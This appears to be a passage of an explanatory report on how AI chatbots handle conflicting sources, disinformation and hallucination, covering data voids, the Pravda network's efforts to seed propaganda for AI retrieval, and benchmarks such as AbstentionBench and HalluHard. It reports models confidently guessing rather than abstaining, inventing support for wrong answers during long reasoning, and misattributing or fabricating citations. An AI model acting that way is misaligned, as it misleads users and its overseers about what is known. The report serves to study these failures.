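| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregards the inaccurate source |

Answers to different readings of a question can look like contradictions. Search snippets about when Toyota "first came" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles describe different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a car. A system that uses only the snippets may therefore wrongly detect a conflict. To separate different readings from real disagreement, the annotators asked whether one person could accept all the answers. Someone can believe that buses are better than cars in one city and worse in another, but not that paracetamol both is and isn't more effective than a placebo.

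The misinformation category combines honest mistakes with deliberate falsehoods. The wrong date for *Prison Break*, 30 May 2017, is the day the season ended, so somebody probably mixed up two dates. An answer can simply omit an error like that. A deliberate falsehood usually needs a reply, because the user may have heard it already. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how researchers then asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. Google's Gemini rejected the premise and traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign, which is more useful to someone who believed the claim than an answer that omits it.

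Cattan and colleagues found that models generally gave accurate answers grounded in the search results, but often did not present them in a way that suited the type of conflict. For example, an answer can report an old count and a new one faithfully but mislead readers by presenting them as two opinions. Prompting the models to identify the type of conflict first improved performance substantially, but many answers were still inappropriate.

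The five cases of misinformation are weak evidence of how often people encounter it. The researchers suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top ten results. But the researchers also drew their questions from general datasets, not from topics on which people were spreading falsehoods.

### How much a second source should count

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. From memory, the model gives A a 70% probability, but a retrieved page gives B, and pages like it are right 80% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 such questions, A is right on 700 and B on 300. If the page's errors are independent of the model's, the page correctly gives B on 240 of the 300 and wrongly gives B on 140 of the 700. So B is right in 240 of the 380 cases where the page gives it, or 63%.

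A second independent page of the same quality would also give B in 192 of those 240 cases and in 28 of the 140. When both pages give B, its probability rises to 87% (192 of 220). A copy of the first page would give B in all 380 cases, so the probability would stay at 63%.

The general rule uses odds, the chance that B is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If a source is right on a share *r* of such questions, then:

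Odds of B with the source = odds of B without it × *r* / (1 − *r*)

At 80% the multiplier is 4, so the odds go from 3:7 to 12:7 with one source and to 48:7 with two.

| Evidence for B | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 30% |
| One page | 63% |
| One page and a copy of it | 63% |
| One page and another that has a 50% chance of being a copy | 72% |
| Two independent pages | 87% |
| Five independent pages | 99.8% |

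A system that mistook five copies for five independent pages would therefore be almost certain of B when the evidence supports only 63%.

No fixed rule for choosing between documents and memory works in every case. In the 380 conflicts above, always following the page gives 140 wrong answers, and always keeping to memory gives 240. But if memory favoured A at 90%, B would be right in only 31% of conflicts, and the model should keep its own answer. The penalty for a wrong answer matters too. Under the earlier rule for selective answering, a 63% chance of being right is enough to answer when the penalty is 1 but not when it is 4. With the higher penalty, the system should describe the conflict instead of choosing, unless it finds a second independent source.

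A real system rarely knows any of these numbers. Independence is especially hard to judge, because pages often don't state where they got a claim. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. It writes almost nothing itself and mainly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A model's memory may not be independent of the pages it retrieves either. If it learned a fact from a Wikipedia article and then retrieves the same article, their agreement adds no evidence.

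A source's reliability is difficult to estimate because it varies from claim to claim. In June 2025, the British newspaper The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both reported that China had sent cargo planes to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, judged the claim false, although it had given the two outlets trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100. Such a score describes an outlet's general record, not the probability that a particular story is true. The two reports also count as only one source if one outlet took the story from the other or both took it from the same place. An overall score is even less useful for judging a page that someone wrote to spread one particular falsehood.

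The 70% for memory is doubtful as well, since models are often overconfident, as in the tests by Muhamed and colleagues.

Counting sources is harder when a question has several correct answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduces RAMDocs, a benchmark that combines ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents. It also proposes MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate their answers, and combines the results. On a different benchmark, where documents conflict but only one answer is correct, MADAM-RAG beat putting all the documents into one prompt by 15.8 points with Llama-3.3-70B and 19.2 points with Qwen2.5-72B.

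The system scored only 34.4 out of 100 on RAMDocs. When a question has only one correct answer, a system can often discard the document that disagrees with the rest. This is riskier in RAMDocs, where that document may be false or may be the only one about another person with the same name.

### Where only bad pages exist

Some topics have few or no reliable pages, which researchers call a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, give the example of a parent who asks whether a little-known supplement is safe for a child, when a seller wrote every page about it. With no useful memory of the supplement and no independent source, the system cannot check the seller's claims, and the best it can do is tell the user so.

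The researchers set up 56 such topics, published a single page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. Only 26.8% of the content that the chatbots used or cited came with any warning. Asking a sceptical question made the page appear only slightly less often, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects. A chatbot can use or cite a page without endorsing it, but users have little reason to doubt the page if the answer doesn't include a warning.

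Obscure names create voids in the news too. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in an attack on Ukraine. Denmark's defence command denied that it had an F-16 instructor of that name. The web held almost nothing else about a Jepp Hansen, and Sadeghi reports that several chatbots repeated the story as fact. By contrast, every chatbot but one correctly blamed Russia for the massacre in Bucha, which news organisations had covered at length in many languages.

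Some propagandists say openly that they publish text to influence AI systems. How well this works depends on the questions people ask the systems. In March 2025, NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. UTS (2025), an Australian university, describes a separate audit that gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

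NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to have spread, which makes a high figure more likely. Guerra and colleagues also cite research that attributes these sites' appearance in answers to data voids rather than the volume of propaganda. If that is right, publishing an accurate page on a neglected topic may do more good than removing one of many false pages.

AI has made false pages cheaper to produce. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false content made with AI now accounts for nearly a quarter of the claims that the British fact-checking charity checks. Its staff select those claims, so the figure does not measure how much of the web is false AI content. Some of this material turns up in search results. Sadeghi names two Russian propaganda fronts, the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post", that look like American local newspapers and rely partly on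 AI. Chatbots repeated their stories.

Russian and Chinese state media have also quoted chatbots' answers to support their own claims. When a search engine indexes an article containing such a quote, another model can retrieve it as evidence. In the calculation above, the article counts as a copy, even though it looks like a new source.

The problem is worse in some languages. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Much state media reporting is accurate, but when one government controls many outlets, their agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is true. NPR cites a study in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

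### How chatbots with search handle false claims

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares its results from August 2024 and August 2025, between which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions. The headline is correct but omits that the chatbots also debunked a larger share of the claims. The combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). The table adds two audits from the months in between, including NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

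| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it | False, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Over the year, refusals fell by 31 points, false answers rose by 17 and debunks rose by 14. If each false answer cancels one debunk, the chatbots scored 33 in August 2024 and 30 a year later, so answering every question did not improve their score. A higher penalty for false answers makes the drop larger. The invented retrieval system in the first worked example made the same trade-off.

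The trend is far from steady, though. The rate of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. By the same scoring, the result for July 2025 was 55, much better than in August 2024 or August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so one or two unusually hard-to-check claims can change the result a lot.

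NewsGuard blames web search for the increase, which is plausible, but the companies also changed their models during the year. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It tests only claims that are already spreading, so its rates do not apply to ordinary news questions.

None of these audits shows whether people would do better with an ordinary search. NPR and NewsGuard tested this in July 2026 with 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put them to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure. A page of search results failed if every relevant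 link repeated the falsehood.

The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed completely, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The remaining chatbot answers, almost a fifth, were muddled. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions for which they appeared.

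Fifteen stories are a small sample, and answers about the same story are likely to fail together. But the test was lenient toward search engines, since a page passed if just one relevant link was accurate, even if the user would have clicked on another. The chatbots' lead over ordinary links is therefore believable, at least for stories that fact-checkers had already examined, as NewsGuard had for all fifteen.

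Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published fact checks of them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models began answering correctly within days, often citing Full Fact's article, while others continued to give wrong answers.

In one case, most of the models said a picture of a wrecked window in a Ryanair cabin was real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* explains that the picture was AI-generated and doesn't match photos of the actual damage. A passenger really had nearly been sucked out of the window, so a search would probably have returned reliable reports that seemed to support the fake.

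If a model still gives the wrong answer after the fact check appears, it may have failed to retrieve the fact check, or retrieved it but relied on something else. Only the second case is a failure to resolve a conflict. The count of 39 is also not an error rate, because Full Fact chose material it already suspected.

Full Fact found fewer problems of this kind on established topics. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, including some on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. No model repeated the main false claims on the more sensitive civic questions, but several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In such cases, the sources may all be right, and a good answer would specify which nation each rule applies to.

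### Ranking sources, scoring them or showing the disagreement

Search engines already rank sources, and a developer can go further by blocking the worst sites, but other sites can still supply the same claims. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda sites instead. In NPR's test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. This is consistent with bad sources causing bad answers, but stories with little other coverage would produce the same pattern.

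Reliability scores are more flexible than a blocklist because they can lower a page's rank without removing it. They would still have favoured the cargo plane story, and they can rank a correct page too low because it is on an obscure site. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about conspiracy theories where the only existing debunk was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarised it. Scores also can't make up for pages the system can't read, and the most factual news outlets are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. Scores work best as a starting estimate of *r*, which the system then adjusts for the claim in question and for signs of copying.

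Fact checks address the claim itself, so they still apply when a falsehood moves to a new site. In research by Morgan Wack and others that Abu-Fadel summarises, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers choose prominent claims, which other reliable outlets also cover, and this may explain part of the gap. Full Fact's before-and-after tests are better evidence because the claim stays the same, although news reports may have appeared in the same few days. The main weakness of fact checks is that they take time, and a false claim spreads fastest when it is new.

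A system should show the disagreement to the user when a question has several meanings, when experts disagree, or when the system cannot settle the conflict, as in the case where B stands at 63% and an error would have serious consequences. The user then needs to know which source supports which answer, how recent each source is, and whether the sources share an origin. A neutral summary of both sides is a mistake when one side is a fabricated story, because it treats the fabrication as a serious view. The system therefore has to identify the type of conflict before it decides how to present it.

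Where a warning appears in an answer also matters. NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report. The story came from a video that imitated Le Point. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end. Someone who read only the opening would have seen a false story attributed to a respected magazine.

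## What step-by-step reasoning can and cannot correct

Deciding whether sources truly disagree takes reasoning, even when all the documents are good. Developers also use reasoning without documents to reduce errors in answers that a model gives from memory. Reasoning works well when the model has the necessary information but uses it incorrectly, although it sometimes makes the model more likely to guess.

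### The methods and the errors they target

Chain-of-thought targets the errors that models make when they answer in one go. For example, when asked which date falls 90 days after 1 March, the model writes that 30 days lead to 31 March, another 30 to 30 April and the last 30 to 30 May.

Any single chain of reasoning can still contain a mistake. If the model counts 31 days in April, it arrives at 29 May. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the system takes the most common final answer. This corrects occasional mistakes, because they usually lead to different wrong answers while the correct chains agree.

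In chain-of-verification, a model drafts an answer, lists questions that would test the draft's claims, answers each question without looking at the draft, and then corrects the draft. For example, a draft biography might say that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics. When asked separately which prize she won that year, the model may correctly answer chemistry. The method helps only if the model answers the separate questions correctly.

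Other methods hand some steps to software. Li and colleagues describe tool-augmented reasoning, in which a model calls a program such as a calculator, and symbolic reasoning, in which it translates the problem into a formal language that a solver can process. The software removes errors of arithmetic and logic but not errors of translation. If the model counts 1 March as the first of the 90 days, a date calculator will faithfully return 29 May. (A search engine is also a tool, but it brings in new evidence, so it belongs with retrieval.)

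Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers software can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward reasoning that ends in the right answer. The models learn to work through problems in steps, and often to recheck a step or abandon a failed approach. Users can often adjust an effort setting or a token limit to control how long a model reasons. With open-weight models, researchers can also extend the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop.

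### Why reasoning cannot supply a missing fact

Now suppose the question is who won yesterday's football match, and the model cannot search. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* gives a formal argument that more reasoning cannot reveal the result. It has four premises:

1. The question does not give away the answer.
2. The model's weights are fixed, so they contain only what the model learned in training.
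3. Everything the model writes while reasoning comes from its weights, the question and random choices that have nothing to do with the match.
4. Processing data cannot add information about something outside the data. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

It follows that, for a given question:

I(fact; answer) ≤ I(fact; reasoning) ≤ I(fact; weights)

Here I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. The weights may contain general knowledge, such as which team is stronger, and the model can use it to guess that the favourite won. But however long it reasons, it can't work out that yesterday's match was an upset.

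The first premise fails for the date 90 days after 1 March, because the question and the lengths of the months determine the answer and the model only has to compute it. The third premise fails once a model can search, because the results add outside information.

The paper also derives a minimum error rate. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the weights contain I bits of information about the right one, then:

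Share not answered correctly ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ *m*

For a stranger's birthday, *m* is 365 and *I* is zero, so the model must fail on at least 88% of such questions. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would fail 99.7% of the time. But it applies to any method that uses only the model, including voting and self-checking.

Many questions require both facts and reasoning steps. One example in the study is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Reasoning can connect the year of his death to the album's release date, but only if the model has both facts.

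### Facts that reasoning can bring out

The best objection is that models often fail to use information they have. The inequality sets an upper limit, and a direct answer can fall far below it. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their test but could not recall many of them without reasoning.

Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts, which it had usually encoded but often failed to recall, than with popular ones. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

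Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig but not when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reasoning improved GPT-5's recall by 12 points for questions in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and by 19 points for reversed ones, almost closing the gap between the two.

To test why reasoning helps with such simple questions, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% the model achieved with its real reasoning. Using the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation improves recall even when the words carry no information. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

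The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from that list, except the one that stated the answer. The model again answered Birendra. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

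The benefit depends on the recalled facts being true. When every fact in a reasoning trace was correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On a set of simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions can cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question.

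They estimate that keeping only traces with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But their fact checker used web search, so the gain would not come from reasoning alone. A system with web search could also look up the answer directly.

Training can also improve how well models recall facts through reasoning. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. This suggests that training on mathematics had not taught them to search their memory well. Further training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, raised scores on that set by 9.9% but on SimpleQA by only 0.6%. The small gain on SimpleQA is what we would expect from the information argument if the models lacked many of its obscure facts, although training usually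 helps less on unfamiliar kinds of question anyway.

The objection therefore succeeds for facts that are in the weights but hard to reach, though not for yesterday's match.

### When voting entrenches an error

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the same wrong date in 50% of its attempts, the right date in 30%, and various other dates in the rest. The table compares this model with one that gives the right date 50% of the time and one particular wrong date 30% of the time.

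| Attempts in the vote | Right answer wins if its share is 30% | Right answer wins if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 19% | 81% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

With 100 attempts, the first model is almost always wrong, and its answers now look very consistent. A user who treats consistency as a sign of truth will be more confident in the error than before.

Results from real models are consistent with this. *Test-Time Scaling* had five models answer factual questions by voting over up to 15 attempts. Accuracy hardly improved for most of them, and the largest gain on SimpleQA was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the share of wrong answers fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 for a small DeepSeek model.

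Most of that reduction came from abstention. Among the SimpleQA questions on which voting removed a wrong answer, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer to 26% and abstained on the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, gave the right answer to only 3%. This is probably because guesses vary, so "I don't know" can win the vote. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Voting therefore helps expose guesses, but it cannot expose a false belief that the model repeats every time.

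### Errors in long chains

A long chain can fail even when every step is reliable. If an answer needs 20 steps, and each is right 98% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of such chains contain an error. Checking each step before moving on can prevent most of these failures. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and has the model redo each step it rejects. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the whole chain succeeds about 96% of the time. If the checker catches only half of wrong steps, the chain succeeds about 82% of the time.

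A calculator can have a similar effect without checking anything. If 10 of the 20 steps are arithmetic and software makes them exact, all 20 steps are correct about 82% of the time.

A model that checks its own work is a less dependable checker, because it may repeat the mistake. If it misses every error, the success rate stays at 67%. Self-checking still has some basis, because models can sometimes recognise an answer they could not produce. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all models when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they chose it from a list.

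Models are also limited in how well they can recognize false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. The proof assumes that the model is reasonably well calibrated and that there are many more possible false answers than true ones. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model has no basis for telling the true date from the 364 false ones, even when asked to check its answer.

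Real chains rarely match the simple calculation. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so more chains succeed than if errors were independent, and reasoning models can correct earlier steps. Still, *Test-Time Scaling* cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as chains grew longer, partly because errors accumulated.

### Switching reasoning on and turning it up

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more often than its earlier reasoning model, o1, on one of its own tests. The test, PersonQA, asks about publicly available facts about people, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*. The software developer Simon Willison republished the results on his blog but was sceptical of the headlines about them, because OpenAI had shared few details of the test (Willison, 2025).

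| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also more wrong ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. The share of answers that were wrong would then be 25% for o1 and 36% for o3, so answering more questions would not fully explain o3's additional errors. All three models are reasoning models and differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether reasoning caused the increase.

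*Test-Time Scaling* provides a better test because it changes only the reasoning. It tested six models on 800 SimpleQA questions without search. In the table, "off" means no reasoning or the minimum setting, and "on" means a modest amount.

| Model | Correct: off → on | Wrong: off → on | Wrong, as a share of answers given: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
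| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 improved in every respect. The Qwen models abstained more, so they gave far fewer wrong answers but no more right ones. That fits the information argument, since models this small probably lack most of these facts. Gemini answered many more questions, and most of its additional answers were wrong. Whether reasoning reduces hallucination depends heavily on whether it makes a model answer more or less often.

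Reasoning for longer helped much less than switching reasoning on. The study varied how much 14 models reasoned on three sets of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by over 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

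Longer reasoning did help some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points in accuracy on SimpleQA when their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit had cut their reasoning short. Longer reasoning reduced wrong answers by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a small DeepSeek model.

Most of these changes were switches between answering and abstaining. Of the earlier errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA, 93% became abstentions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined.

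One of the study's examples shows how longer reasoning can turn doubt into confidence. The computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI association, in 1993. When asked for the year, gpt-oss-20b abstained at low reasoning effort. At high effort, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", citing a supposed memory of a list on the association's website.

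Such cases were common enough to affect where wrong answers appeared in the reasoning. On average, the model first mentioned its eventual wrong answer 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. It then often made up support for that answer in the remaining text. The study did not test a way to stop this, but the pattern suggests that a checker should see the question and the proposed answer without the reasoning that led to it.

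For factual questions without search, a modest amount of reasoning is a sensible default for a strong model, and more is rarely worthwhile. With a search tool, longer reasoning did raise accuracy in the same study, because the model could use the extra reasoning to find new evidence.

### Why reasoning models answer when they should not

The right response to some questions is to abstain, which takes no extra facts or reasoning steps. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the user asks how much to give the dog without stating its weight. The model should ask for the weight.

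To isolate the effect of training for reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions with missing information, although their training had focused on those subjects. They often invented the missing details and then solved the problem.

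When s1.1 had a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and the language model that judged abstention was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The 24% figure is good evidence that this kind of training can weaken abstention, but a poor estimate of the effect in current models.

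The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

This gap may come from grading that gives no credit for "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing in general. Because a wrong answer loses no points either, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

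Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Ordinary grading gives the cautious model 60 points and the guessing model 64. If graders subtract a point for each wrong answer, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guessing model drops to 28. Developers who choose models by ordinary grading will tend to choose the one that guesses.

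Training that rewards only right answers creates a similar incentive. Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, when the models learned from example answers and people's preferences, but got worse after the stage that rewarded answers confirmed to be correct.

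This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the incentive does not affect all models in the same way. In the SimpleQA results, GPT-5 mini and the Qwen models abstained more with reasoning switched on. Kalai and colleagues also prove only that guessing is the best strategy for a test, which does not show that a particular training run taught a model to guess.

One proposed remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the instructions of mainstream tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Adding a separate hallucination test would do little if dozens of better-known tests still rewarded guessing. Stating the penalty also lets testers check whether a model's confidence is accurate, because a model with accurate confidence should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

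Until such changes are made to training, developers can use a prompt that describes when a model should not give a definite answer. One by Kirichenko and colleagues led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain correctly more often, without a large increase in unnecessary abstentions.

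## Retrieval and reasoning compared on the same questions

Most of the evidence so far concerns search or reasoning on its own. A developer choosing between them needs to know which removes more errors for the same model and questions, and whether using both is better. In the closest test available, adding search lowered the hallucination rate about three times as much as adding reasoning did. But even with search, models misreported many of the real sources they cited.

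### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest design runs one model on the same questions with neither remedy, with reasoning only, with search only, and with both. All four runs are necessary because the remedies can affect each other. Reasoning might be more useful with search if it helps the model choose search terms and compare pages. It might be less useful if search returns the same facts that reasoning would have recalled from memory.

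The results also have to show abstentions separately. In *Over-Searching*, search raised accuracy but lowered correct abstention, and a single error rate would have hidden the drop.

Published results for GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, cover three of the four runs. In *Test-Time Scaling*, reasoning alone roughly doubled the share of correct answers, to 41.4%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1% with both reasoning and search. These numbers come from separate tests, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points. SimpleQA is the easiest case for search because each question has one short answer that some web page states.

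Search can add much less on subjects that the training text covers well. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics.

Google's FACTS benchmarks cover more models but don't allow the same comparison. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* cites the results as evidence that search tools help. The models that Cheng and colleagues list scored higher with search than from memory, but on different questions, so the gap partly depends on which set was harder. Scores also varied much less between models with search, which suggests that the choice of model matters less once a model can look things up. Hacks/Hackers also points out that Google built the benchmark and a Google model has the top score, although a private set of questions makes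 it harder for developers to train for the test.

### How HalluHard works

HalluHard tests long answers on subjects where details are obscure and mistakes have serious consequences. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote the research questions from paper abstracts. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000.

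After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, for three turns in total. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, which gives the judge specific citations to check.

For law, research and medicine, the judge splits each answer into individual claims. It searches for the cited source in up to five rounds, downloads web pages and PDFs in full, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the reference is real and correctly cited, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

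In one of the paper's examples, a model cited the right paper for its claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. An ordinary check that the cited paper exists would have passed this claim.

The judge is strict. In law, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a reference, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. A model can therefore state the law correctly and still hallucinate by this standard, especially if it has to give page numbers from memory. Because the test measures support by cited evidence, it probably overstates how much search improves the truth of answers.

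Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims about research papers. It matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

The judge grades each programming answer as a whole and fails it if it tries to install a package, import something or call a function that doesn't exist, or if it gives a function invented settings. The averages below therefore combine shares of claims with shares of whole answers.

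Abstentions barely count toward the hallucination rates, because the judge does not treat them as hallucinations and the software that extracts claims from legal answers skips expressions of uncertainty. Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each answer, so a model can't improve its score much by saying less. But the rates don't measure whether search made a model more willing to answer, which was the main side effect in earlier tests.

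### What search and reasoning each changed

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 conversations in each of the three claim-based subjects, for up to 1,500 claims per subject. They ran all 200 conversations in programming. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models they tested with search. Opus 4.5 ran at its default effort setting, "high", both times.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
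|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 46.4% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 79.4% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 72.7% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 36.8% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

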